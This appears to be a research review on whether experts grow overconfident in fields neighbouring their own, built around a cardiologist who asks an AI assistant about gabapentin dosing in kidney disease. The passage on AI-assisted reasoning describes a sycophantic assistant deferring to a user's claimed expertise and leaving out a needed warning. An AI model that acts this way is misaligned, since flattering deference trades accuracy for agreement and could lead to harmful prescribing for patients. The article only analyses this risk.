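# Adjacent expertise and overconfidence in AI-assisted reasoning

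## What does it mean to be overconfident just outside one's own field?

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Psychologists have measured it for about half a century, mostly by giving people quizzes and asking how well they think they did. Experts such as doctors, engineers and lawyers often have to judge questions in neighbouring fields, and they increasingly do so with an AI assistant. The worry is that competence in their own field makes them too confident in the neighbouring one, and that an assistant that treats them as experts there won't correct the mistake. There is less direct evidence on neighbouring fields than the idea's popularity suggests.

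Suppose a cardiologist wants to prescribe the painkiller gabapentin to a patient with heart failure, advanced kidney disease and nerve pain. The cardiologist asks an AI assistant about the dose, mentions being a doctor, and says the usual dose should be fine. This patient needs a lower dose, because gabapentin leaves the body through the kidneys, and failing kidneys clear it so slowly that it builds up.

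That short message mixes three kinds of expertise. Demonstrated expertise is competence a person has shown on the kind of question at issue, here a record of correctly dosing drugs for patients with failing kidneys. Self-perceived expertise is how much the cardiologist believes they know about such dosing. Claimed expertise is what the user tells the assistant about their profession or training. The assistant usually cannot verify this claim. Here the claim is true, but the assistant learns very little from it, since "doctor" covers both nephrologists and dermatologists.

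People can misjudge their own skill even in the field they are training in. The psychologist David Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Thirty-six failed the test, but only three of them realised it before they saw a video of their own performance, and only 17 did afterwards.

### How near is a neighbouring field?

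An adjacent field is one that shares vocabulary, methods or problems with a person's own, but in which that person has neither training nor a record of tested performance. For a cardiologist, kidney medicine is an adjacent field, but contract law is not. The more general concept of knowledge distance describes how far the knowledge a task requires is from what a person knows.

Adjacency depends more on the question than on the department's name. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) defines a field by a set of questions, which may be far narrower than an academic discipline. He notes that the borders blur, since biochemists and molecular biologists work on some of the same problems with different resources. Drug dosing in kidney disease is likewise only partly within a cardiologist's field. Digoxin, an old heart drug, leaves the body through the kidneys, as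 gabapentin does, and cardiologists have long had to adjust its dose for kidney patients. Dosing gabapentin is a question in a neighbouring field. For Ballantyne, an expert needs both enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. A cardiologist may well have most of the skill that the gabapentin question calls for, such as reading a trial and estimating kidney function, but lack the particular facts.

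Distance from one's own field is also a matter of degree. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and final-year high school students a set of fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, the opening fight of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history explained the events best, followed by historians of other places and periods, and then the students. The second group is a clear example of people working in an adjacent field, but Ballantyne doesn't report how sure they were of their explanations.

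Ballantyne writes about epistemic trespassing, in which people competent in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. His lead example is Linus Pauling, the Nobel-winning chemist who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne argues that trespassers should usually lower their confidence, but he doesn't object to people looking into questions outside their field. On that view, the cardiologist does nothing wrong by asking about gabapentin, but trespasses by adding the opinion that the usual dose should be fine.

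### Calibration, and three ways to be overconfident

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, gives the usual example of a perfectly calibrated person, who is right about 70% of the time when reporting 70% confidence.

Suppose the cardiologist answers 20 questions on dosing in kidney disease, reports 90% confidence in each answer, and gets 14 right. If her confidence were well calibrated, she would have gotten about 18 right.

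overconfidence = average confidence − share correct = 90% − 14/20 = 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a score of 14 or lower would occur in about one quiz in 90. But the score is only an average, so the cardiologist can't tell from it which six answers were wrong.

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is overrating one's own score, as when someone believes he got five questions right but got only three. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when a student thinks she got the top score but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. For instance, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the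 length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. The 20-question example combines overprecision with overestimation, because a person who is too sure of each answer will also expect too high a score. To separate the two, Moore and Healy ask people about their total over a whole set of questions.

Overestimation (rating one's score too high) and overplacement (rating one's rank too high) tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people tend to overrate their scores but underrate their rank, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to limited information rather than vanity. People finish a quiz with a rough impression of how they did, and they blend it with what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected 5 out of 10 and got 2 might guess 3. They know even less about how other people did, so their guess for others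 stays closer to the original 5, say at 4. They therefore overrate their score while underrating their rank. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* reports the opposite pattern: respondents placed themselves about ten percentile points too high on average, while the median respondent guessed one correct answer too few.

Recognizing that specialists know more than you do does little to prevent overconfidence about a specific question. A cardiologist may readily grant that any nephrologist knows more about kidneys and still be much too sure about a particular dose.

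Researchers can also detect inflated self-perceived expertise without scoring people on a quiz, by measuring overclaiming, which means claiming to be familiar with things that do not exist. In the Nautilus interview *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning describes students at the end of a course on psychology and law who said they knew legal concepts that he and his colleagues had invented.

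### The Dunning-Kruger effect is a different claim

Many people would attribute the cardiologist's overconfidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested college students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate their own results. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), they reported that students in the bottom quarter ranked on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They attributed this to a "dual burden". Answering well often requires the same knowledge as recognising a good answer, so people without that knowledge make mistakes and fail to notice them.

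The dispute since then has been mostly about the cause. Some of the gap between people's self-estimates and their scores is arithmetic. As Scientific American points out, the bottom quarter of any group beats 12.5% of it on average, so anyone there who makes the common guess of "somewhat above average" will miss by about 50 points. The top students in the original work guessed the 68th percentile, hardly higher than the bottom students did. Regression to the mean adds to the gap. A test score is partly luck, so researchers who sort people by score put many of the unlucky in the bottom group. When they subtract the same score from the person's self-estimate, the bad luck shows up as overconfidence. In Fortune (2023), one group of critics described reproducing the pattern with randomly generated data for 1,154 fictional people.

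McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured skill and estimation error on separate puzzles so that luck on one set could not affect the other measurement. They had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual puzzles to measure each person's skill, and then 90 more, with a confidence rating after every one. The familiar pattern appeared again, with less skilled people overrating themselves more. But on individual puzzles, weak solvers were less confident than strong ones. They were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones only to the extent that they had less information to judge from. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that low scores, rather than poor self-insight, cause the effect.

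Dunning disagrees, citing a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades instead of their scores on the exam they were predicting. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. He also cites two studies, each with more than 3,500 people, in which the statistical model that best fitted the errors was one where poor performers were worse at judging their own answers. Those studies used logic and grammar, while McIntosh's used shapes, which may account for part of the disagreement. Both sides find that low scorers overrate themselves on such tests, but the explanation remains open. The pattern also does not hold for every subject. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it.

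According to the University of Bath, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (Dawson and de Meza, 2026) found the reverse of this effect. After allowing for randomness in both scores and self-estimates across large datasets, it found that the most able people were the most overconfident. If that holds up, the popular picture of the confident fool is hard to defend. But the finding still concerns ability on the same test whose scores people were predicting, which for the cardiologist would be a test of cardiology.

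None of these studies tests the claim about adjacent fields. The Dunning-Kruger effect is found by comparing people who do badly on a test with people who do well on it. It would predict that a cardiologist and an accountant who know equally little about kidney dosing will both overrate their knowledge. The claim about adjacent expertise is that knowing cardiology adds to the overconfidence, so the cardiologist will be surer than the accountant. To test it, a researcher would have to hold knowledge of the neighbouring field constant and vary expertise in the home field. Ballantyne does connect the two ideas, predicting that trespassers will be blind to their incompetence for the reason Kruger and Dunning gave. Dunning, however, distinguishes them. In Nautilus he calls trespassing "a different syndrome", in which people rely on soft cues about themselves, such as a Harvard degree, and lose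 track of where their competence ends.

### What has to be true for adjacent expertise to be a risk

Adjacent expertise endangers AI-assisted reasoning only if a person's confidence carries over from their home field, their accuracy does not, and the assistant fails to correct the resulting errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cardiologist correctly answers 90 of 100 cardiology questions but only 65 of 100 kidney questions. If their confidence on the kidney questions also drops to 65%, they are not overconfident and will probably look up the answer or call a nephrologist. If it stays at 85%, it exceeds their accuracy by 20 points, and many of the 35 wrong answers will feel right. But if an assistant persuades them to fix 30 of those errors without changing any correct answers, only five remain, fewer than the 10 they make in cardiology without help.

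Whether confidence carries over from one field to another is partly a question about personality, and the research conflicts. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, find a "core overconfidence" that is stable across subjects and over time. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, find mixed evidence and think the situation matters more. They had 381 baseball fans predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights from photographs. Overrating one's score on one task barely predicted overrating it on another (an average correlation of 0.12). But when 138 of the fans came back ten months later, those who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others, while accuracy on one task did not predict accuracy on any other. Because the tasks were unrelated, the study does not show whether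 overconfidence carries over between neighbouring fields. If Lawson and colleagues are right, a cardiologist's overconfidence may come from personality rather than profession.

Experts probably keep some of their accuracy just outside their own field. Wineburg's historians kept only part of their advantage outside their specialism, so the danger of overconfidence should depend on how far the topic is from what the expert knows and on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

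The assistant may be sycophantic, meaning that it shifts towards the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. The cardiologist's message gives it both a view to agree with and a credential to defer to. Dunning expects flattering chatbots to make overconfidence worse, though this is his judgment and not an experimental result. Researchers can measure how far assistants give way to self-described experts. The assistant may also leave out the warning about kidney function because it assumes that a doctor already knows it. Or it may give the right dose and the cardiologist may dismiss it. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to discount AI advice that they should have taken.

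## Do experts overrate what they know in neighbouring fields?

Psychologists have shown in several experiments that people who feel like experts in a subject tend to claim knowledge of it that they cannot have. There is much less evidence that the feeling carries over into neighbouring fields, and some results suggest that it doesn't.

A direct test would compare the confidence of cardiologists and accountants who know equally little about kidney medicine. Researchers have mostly run only parts of this test. Some measured confidence without scoring any answers. Others measured confidence and scored answers, but asked people about their own subject or one clearly unrelated to it.

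### Claiming to know things that do not exist

The psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning ran the best-known experiments, published as *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). They measured overclaiming by mixing invented terms into lists of real ones.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 finance terms. Twelve of the terms were real, including inflation, home equity and Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the fake terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The experiment measured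 how expert people felt, and the fake terms were presented as part of finance rather than a neighbouring field.

The same link appeared in biology, literature, philosophy and geography, and it was specific to each subject. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology in particular. If a sense of expertise carried over to every other subject, the same people should have been just as ready to claim knowledge of fake philosophy terms.

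That counts against the crudest worry about experts, that success in one field makes a person feel clever about all of them. It doesn't settle the matter for neighbouring fields, because biology and philosophy are far apart and people know which is which. Atir proposes that people judge how well they know a biological term partly from how much they think they know about biology. A cardiologist asked about gabapentin in kidney disease would also have to judge from how much she thinks she knows about some broader field, and it isn't obvious which. Her self-rating may be suitably low if she thinks of the question as nephrology, but it will be high if she thinks of it as prescribing, which she does every day. In that case, the domain-specific link predicts overconfidence.

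People might also claim to know a fake term to look well informed. To test this, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms on their list, which included "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual", were fictitious. Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* reports that the warning reduced overclaiming overall but did not weaken the link between overclaiming and self-perceived knowledge. That makes showing off an unlikely explanation, since people who know a list contains fake terms risk looking foolish if they claim to know them. With so few people in the warned group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest weakening of the link.

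To test whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming, which the earlier results don't show, the researchers tried changing how expert people felt. They randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about very obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz then rated their general knowledge of geography higher than the others did. All the groups recognised real places such as Philadelphia, but the easy-quiz group was more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. There is a real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington State, so a few of them may have half-remembered it. The easy quiz can hardly have taught people anything about obscure towns, so the extra claims probably came from feeling more knowledgeable.

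Every item in that experiment was a place name, so it can't show whether people who have just done well on American cities also become more confident about the country's climate or geology, which would be a fair test of a neighbouring field.

### What real knowledge does

The people in these experiments varied in how expert they felt, but most real experts also know a great deal. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) separated the effects of knowledge from those of feeling expert. They pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and in developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated people's expertise. The more people knew about a topic, the less they claimed to know its fake terms. Feeling like an expert had the opposite effect. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among the people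 who felt most expert, who were also the most prone to it.

Atir and her co-authors call the protection that knowledge gives against claiming to know meaningless terms "modest". They also found that knowledgeable people judge more automatically whether they know a term. Less knowledgeable people are more likely to deliberate, which may lead them to find a meaningless term familiar.

The fake terms came from the topics in which the researchers measured expertise, so this too is evidence about a person's own field. But it suggests how experts could go wrong in a neighbouring one. In their own field, experts have both the feeling that encourages overclaiming and the knowledge that restrains it. If they have the same feeling in a neighbouring field but much less of the knowledge, they should overclaim more there. The earlier finding that the feeling is tied to a subject is a reason to doubt that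 it always carries over. An experiment could test this by giving cardiologists fake terms from both cardiology and nephrology.

A little real knowledge of a subject may make people more likely to overrate what they know about it. In *Learning More Than You Can Know* (2025), Atir and Dunning compared students who had just taken an introductory finance class with students from a control class. They report that the finance students claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms and were more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives attached to their answers. The confidence result is a useful addition because students risk nothing by ticking a box that says a term sounds familiar.

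Students in the psychology and law class that Dunning described in Nautilus also overclaimed more than students in a control class. Two years later they still did, although forgetting might have narrowed the gap.

Students usually choose their own classes, so those who pick finance may already differ from other students. Atir and Dunning addressed this in two further experiments. They asked participants to imagine a consulting job and randomly assigned them to introductory training on GPS or on a control topic. People who had learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of made-up GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers controlled for test performance.

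That last result is the closest the overclaiming research comes to testing adjacent expertise. The uncovered material lay just outside what the trained participants had learned, and they were more confident about it than untrained participants with the same test performance. This is close to the comparison between the cardiologist and the accountant. However, the participants were beginners who had received only a short introduction, and everything they judged was still labelled GPS. A specialist with 20 years of practice has had far more chances to discover the limits of their knowledge.

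The GPS and classroom results can be reconciled with the finding that knowledge protects against overclaiming if a first course raises people's opinion of themselves faster than it teaches them to spot a fake term. Atir and Dunning attribute the effect partly to that raised opinion and partly to a rough grasp of the subject, which lets people invent plausible meanings for terms they have never seen. All three papers share two authors, so a replication by another team would be more useful than another experiment from the same laboratory.

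### Physics students reading about music

In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein tested people both in a subject they had studied and in one they mostly had not. They recruited 70 people at the University of Wisconsin who had taken at least two university courses in either physics or music theory. Some had taken many more, up to 11 in physics and 15 in music. Over two days, each person read 32 one-paragraph texts, half on physics and half on music, which graduate students in the two subjects had written at an introductory level. Each text explained one central principle. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they could judge an inference from that principle, then marked an actual inference as true or false.

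Glenberg and Epstein chose physics and music because the two have little overlap, so this is a test of an unrelated field. The study is famous for what it found within each subject, but the comparison between subjects is more relevant here. Their regression estimates how confidence and accuracy changed with each additional course, holding the number of courses in the other subject constant:

| | Each extra physics course | Each extra music course |
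|---|---|---|
| Confidence on physics texts (1 to 6) | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| Confidence on music texts (1 to 6) | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Correct answers on physics texts | +2.8 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Correct answers on music texts | +1.6 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |

On these estimates, among students who have never studied music theory, a student with five physics courses is more confident about the physics texts than a student with two (5.3 against 4.9), but less confident about the music texts (4.1 against 4.5). The student with five courses also gets slightly more of the music questions right, about 72% against 68%. Physics training therefore went with lower confidence about music and, if anything, better performance, which is the reverse of what we would expect if overconfidence spread from one field to another.

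The drop in confidence on the music texts is less certain than the table suggests, because the statistical test did not show that it was distinguishable from zero. The test showed only that physics courses affected confidence differently for the two kinds of text. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that physics students become more confident about music as they learn more physics.

Glenberg and Epstein think people mostly based their ratings on which field they identified with. A student who thought "I'm a physics person" would rate the physics texts high and the music texts lower, without assessing how well they had understood each one. To test this, the researchers replaced each person's ratings with two numbers computed from their course record, one for all the physics texts and one for all the music texts. These numbers predicted right and wrong answers about as well as the real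 ratings had.

Such a label is good enough to tell physics from music, but it would be less help with a text on acoustics, which belongs partly to both. Nobody in the study had to decide whether a borderline topic was part of their own field, as people must when they deal with a neighbouring one.

Within a single subject, people's confidence told them almost nothing. Glenberg and Epstein measured this with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of texts where a person was surer about one than the other and got exactly one of them right, and count how often the surer one was the right one:

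gamma = (pairs where the surer answer was right − pairs where it was wrong) ÷ all such pairs

A gamma of 1 means confidence sorts right from wrong perfectly, and 0 means it is useless. If six of ten pairs are in the right order, gamma is (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2. The averages were 0.06 for music and 0.02 for physics, neither distinguishable from zero. When people rated their confidence in an answer they had just given, gamma rose to 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics, so trying a question evidently taught them something that reading the text had not.

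Glenberg and Epstein call this calibration, but they don't mean matching confidence to the share of right answers. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, call it resolution, or knowing which of one's answers are better than others. Someone can have perfect resolution and still be 20 percentage points too confident about every answer. We also can't tell from the Wisconsin figures whether anyone was overconfident in the strict sense, because a rating of 5 out of 6 has no corresponding percentage.

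The study's best-known conclusion is that expertise makes people worse at judging their own understanding. On the physics texts, the regression predicted a respectable gamma of 0.32 for students with an average number of music courses and no physics courses, but only 0.02 for students with an average number of both.

*Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) points out that this conclusion, which had been cited more than 100 times by then, rests on the wrong test. Glenberg and Epstein had shown that physics courses related differently to gamma on physics texts than to gamma on music texts, but not that the relation on physics texts was itself negative. Music courses showed no such pattern. Glenberg and Epstein had also judged each person's understanding of a text from a single true-or-false question, which people can get right by guessing.

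Jee and his co-authors ran a modified version with 98 undergraduates in Chicago, using baseball as the field of expertise. The students read five texts about baseball and five on general topics, predicted how many of five questions they would answer correctly on each, and then answered them. A separate 45-item quiz measured their baseball knowledge. Students who knew more about baseball tended to score higher on the baseball texts and make higher predictions. Their predictions also tended to be closer to their real scores (a correlation of 0.25), but baseball knowledge had almost no relation to resolution (a correlation of −0.08, which could easily be chance).

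On average the students were underconfident, predicting 2.5 correct answers per baseball text and getting 3.1. Few of them knew baseball very well, so the study provides little evidence about top experts. But it removes much of the support for the claim that knowing a subject makes people worse at judging how well they understand it.

Older evidence suggests that feeling knowledgeable makes mistakes harder to notice. Glenberg and Epstein cite an experiment in which Bradley (1981) had undergraduates rank their knowledge of 12 subjects, then take a short test on each and rate their confidence in every answer. The students scored better in the subjects they ranked higher, but they were also more confident in their wrong answers there. They were less sure of their mistakes in the subjects they ranked lower, which is what should happen when someone leaves their own field.

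### Explaining one's own subject

Explaining how something works takes more knowledge than naming it or answering a question about it. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked whether expertise helps people judge how well they can explain things. They compared people's confidence before explaining a topic in full with their rating of their own understanding afterwards. A large drop means the first rating was too high. Nobody has to mark the explanations, but the only check on people's first rating is their own second one.

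Fisher and Keil found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of phenomena, but writing the explanations showed them that this confidence was unwarranted. People with more education judged themselves accurately on familiar everyday topics, but they too overrated themselves on topics from the area of their college major. Fisher and Keil attributed this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten since they studied the subject.

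The experiments concern college majors, which are people's own fields rather than neighbouring ones, but they may still apply to some neighbouring questions. Specialists once studied some of what now lies outside their specialty, and they could remember having known it even after forgetting the material itself. A cardiologist, for example, learned a good deal about kidneys in medical school but may have forgotten much of it since.

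Trying to explain one topic can also lower people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated topics. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. This is in tension with the finding that overclaiming in one subject doesn't extend to others. The ratings fell after a difficulty, and a different experiment would be needed to show that they also rise after a success, so that a doctor who has just handled a hard heart case feels surer about kidneys.

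### Doctors outside their specialty

Medicine offers the closest tests of how experts reason in neighbouring fields, because specialists share a basic training and patients may first see a specialist in the wrong field. Hashem, Chi and Friedman, in *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), gave four patient cases each to 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine. They expected doctors to diagnose cases from outside their specialty as if the cases belonged to it. To test this, the researchers analysed what the doctors said as they worked and the probabilities they gave to each possible diagnosis.

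The specialists did try to "pull" cases towards their own field. They thought of more possible diagnoses within their specialty than outside it, and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities. The study had 32 doctors with four cases each, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale. The authors write only that their data "seem to confirm" the hypothesis.

A doctor can make this kind of mistake without feeling expert in someone else's field. A cardiologist who is properly modest about nephrology can still mistake breathlessness caused by failing kidneys for a heart problem. The cardiologist is then confident about cardiology, which would be reasonable if cardiology were the right subject. This fits the finding that overclaiming stays within a subject, and it suggests that at least part of the risk for experts is misjudging which subject a question belongs to.

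The experiment shows the probabilities the doctors assigned to each diagnosis, but to call them overconfident, one would also have to compare those probabilities with how often each diagnosis was correct. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, cites evidence that specialists working outside their area are less efficient diagnosticians than generalists and give lower-quality care, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This matches Wineburg's experiment with historians, but there is no record of how sure the experts were in either case. Comparing one group of doctors' probabilities with another group's poor results would not show overconfidence.

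Doctors' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy even in their own field. Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013), in *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, found that physicians generally overestimated their ability to diagnose both straightforward and complex simulated cases. According to The People's Pharmacy's *Some Physicians Are Overconfident about Their Diagnostic Accuracy*, the researchers gave 118 physicians four cases of varying difficulty. About half of them got the easy cases right, and 6% got the most difficult ones right. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easy cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

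If a rating of 6.4 out of 10 is treated as 64% confidence, the doctors were nearly 60 percentage points too confident on the hardest cases, compared with about 20 on the easy ones, because their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence barely changed. Experts also face harder questions when they move into a neighbouring field. If their confidence adjusts as little as the doctors' did, they will be overconfident even if changing fields has no effect of its own. More confident doctors were also less likely to ask for further tests or for a consultant's help, the step most likely to help someone who is out of their depth.

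Another study of difficult cases had a more encouraging result. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct but are you right* in Today's Hospitalist, Friedman and his colleagues asked experienced internists, residents and medical students to diagnose cases and to judge whether each diagnosis was correct. The experienced internists judged correctly in 64% of cases and the residents in 63%. The students reached 78%, because the cases were far beyond them and they knew it. Part of that is arithmetic, since anyone who gets 80% of cases wrong and always expects to be wrong will judge correctly 80% of the time. Still, the students recognised their limits, as one would want a cardiologist to do with an unfamiliar kidney question. Physicians in this study more often doubted a correct diagnosis than felt sure of a wrong one.

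Fraundorf and colleagues reviewed the research on doctors' self-assessment and concluded that it predicts actual performance only weakly to moderately, and that when doctors are miscalibrated, they are often overconfident. But they also cite evidence that people can tell which categories of knowledge they are stronger in, even ones as close as ankle problems and knee problems. In a related experiment, learners who could skip questions outside their knowledge tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. A doctor with this awareness could be overconfident about everything and still be less confident about a neighbouring field than about their own.

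*The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons Can Bias Medical Decision* (Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues, 2020) tested 278 physicians who treat diseases of the liver and gut on general knowledge unrelated to medicine. The physicians judged 50 statements, such as the false claim that the Euphrates runs through Baghdad. They rated each one on a scale from 0% (certain it was false) to 100% (certain it was true), choosing 50% if they had no idea.

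Cucchetti and colleagues' calibration curve suggests that, on questions far from their profession, these specialists as a group were, if anything, underconfident, although the researchers conclude that they have "some degree of self-confidence bias". Low probabilities were too high and high probabilities were too low. Suppose a doctor gives statements a 20% chance of being true when only 10% of them are. That doctor is 80% sure that each statement is false and should be 90% sure. A doctor who says 80% when 90% are true is also underconfident. Only about one in five of the doctors contacted took part, and people who volunteer for a test of general knowledge may not be typical.

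### How close the evidence comes

Three of these studies deal directly with neighbouring fields, but each covers only part of the question. Hashem and colleagues recorded a form of confidence, while the studies of specialists' quality of care and of historians measured performance. The GPS experiments are the next most relevant because they measured confidence just beyond what people had learned, but the participants were beginners.

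The remaining evidence is suggestive. Studies of people in their own field show that feeling expert can lead them to claim knowledge they don't have, and that their confidence can stay high while their accuracy falls. Studies of unrelated fields show little sign that overconfidence spreads that far. The physics students were no surer about music, and the liver specialists were cautious about rivers. Confidence in a neighbouring field might follow either pattern. None of the studies in the table measured both confidence and accuracy in established experts answering questions from a field next to their own.

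| Study | Whose expertise | How far the test lay from it | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medical errors as a result of specialization* | Physicians from four subspecialties | Neighbouring field | Confidence, as probabilities for each diagnosis |
| *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* | Medical specialists | Neighbouring field | Accuracy, as efficiency of diagnosis and quality of care |
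| Wineburg's historians, described by Ballantyne | Historians of other places and periods | Neighbouring field | Accuracy, as quality of explanation |
| *Learning More Than You Can Know* | Students after a first course; people after short GPS training | Own subject, including GPS material just outside the training | Both |
| *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* | People who felt knowledgeable about finance, biology and other subjects | Own subject | Confidence, as claims about fake terms, with a check on real finance knowledge |
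| Atir and colleagues | People with varying knowledge, including experts in medicine and developmental psychology | Own subject | Both |
| Fisher and Keil | People with a college major | Own subject, years later for some | Confidence, before and after explaining |
| Jee and colleagues | Students with varying knowledge of baseball | Own subject | Both |
| Meyer and colleagues | Physicians | Own field, easy and hard cases | Both |
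| Friedman and colleagues, in Today's Hospitalist | Internists, residents and medical students | Own field, hard cases | Both |
| Glenberg and Epstein | Students of physics or music theory | Own subject and an unrelated one | Both |
| Cucchetti and colleagues | Liver and gut specialists | Unrelated, general knowledge | Both |
| *Broad effects of shallow understanding* | No particular expertise | Unrelated everyday topics | Confidence |

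## Why might competence in one field mislead in the next?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why experts might be too confident in a neighbouring field. A cardiologist may think she is good at prescribing in general and assume this includes gabapentin. A question about gabapentin may look like one she has answered hundreds of times. Being a specialist may make her feel entitled to stop listening. Or her patients and colleagues may prefer a firm answer, and she may never find out that hers was wrong. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different mistakes and call for different remedies.

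### Judging from a general view of oneself

Joyce Ehrlinger and David Dunning argued in *How Chronic Self-Views Influence (and Potentially Mislead) Estimates of Performance* (2003) that when people guess how well they did on a test, they base much of the guess on their general opinion of their own ability. In one experiment, everyone took the same test. Some were told it measured abstract reasoning, which they thought they were good at, and others were told it measured computer programming, which they thought they were bad at. The first group guessed higher scores but did no better.

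The same habit can make people underconfident. In another of the experiments, women rated their scientific ability lower than men did and guessed lower scores on a science quiz, although they scored about as well. Likewise, a cardiologist who remembers being bad at kidney medicine might doubt a correct answer.

If this explanation is correct, relabelling a question, say from nephrology to prescribing, should change an expert's confidence but not her accuracy. That fits the earlier finding that physics and music students rated texts according to the field they identified with. But Ehrlinger and Dunning tested students on general abilities, not professionals on a neighbouring field.

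### Familiar words, different causes

Psychologists who study problem-solving distinguish a problem's surface features, such as its setting and vocabulary, from its structural features, which determine what solutions will work. An expert may recognise the surface of a problem and apply a solution that doesn't fit its structure.

In the classic experiment on this subject, people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any beam strong enough to kill it would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read a story in which soldiers converge on a fort. According to Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, about 30% of them solved the problem, three times the rate among people who had not read the story. About 75% solved it when the experimenters hinted that the story might be relevant, so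 many people had remembered the story but had not thought of using it.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, found that surface and structural features both influence which earlier problem people draw on when solving a new one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people seldom apply a solution spontaneously when the old and new problems come from different fields and look different. They are more likely to do so, even several days later, if the problems share one striking surface feature.

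In those experiments the old solution worked, and the difficulty was remembering to use it. Experts in a neighbouring field may instead apply an old solution to a question that looks familiar but needs a different one. Negative transfer occurs when earlier learning makes someone perform worse than they would have without it. Gentner and her co-authors describe an experiment in which Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. People did worse when a new problem reused the story from one principle but required another. Dinsmore et al. (2014) also found "ample evidence" of negative transfer.

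Jennifer Wiley showed that knowing a subject well can mislead people on a different task. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (1997) and the later paper *Expertise as mental set*, she used puzzles that ask for one word that goes with three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", a baseball fan is likely to think of "home", as in home plate, but the answer is "glass". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on these misleading puzzles than people who knew little. This is the closest thing to a demonstration that experts can do worse than novices because of their expertise. However, the task was a word game unrelated to baseball, and the puzzles were designed to mislead fans.

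*Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* summarises evidence that experts tend to group problems by their deep structure, while novices tend to group them by surface features. A physicist might group a spring problem with a ramp problem because conservation of energy solves both. This evidence is a serious objection to the idea that familiar words easily fool experts.

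The skill may not extend far beyond the expert's field, though. Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, propose that experts find a problem's deep structure by working out how its visible features interact. If so, the cardiologist can't see what kind of problem she has because she doesn't know how gabapentin and failing kidneys interact.

The surface-similarity explanation predicts that experts will mistakenly give answers that would have been right in their own field, and that they will do so less often when the question is reworded without the familiar vocabulary. Novices have no such answers to carry over, so their mistakes should be more varied.

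### Expert status and closed-mindedness

In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that social norms entitle experts to be fairly dogmatic, so people who feel like experts become less open to other views. The researchers called this "earned dogmatism" and reported support for it in six experiments.

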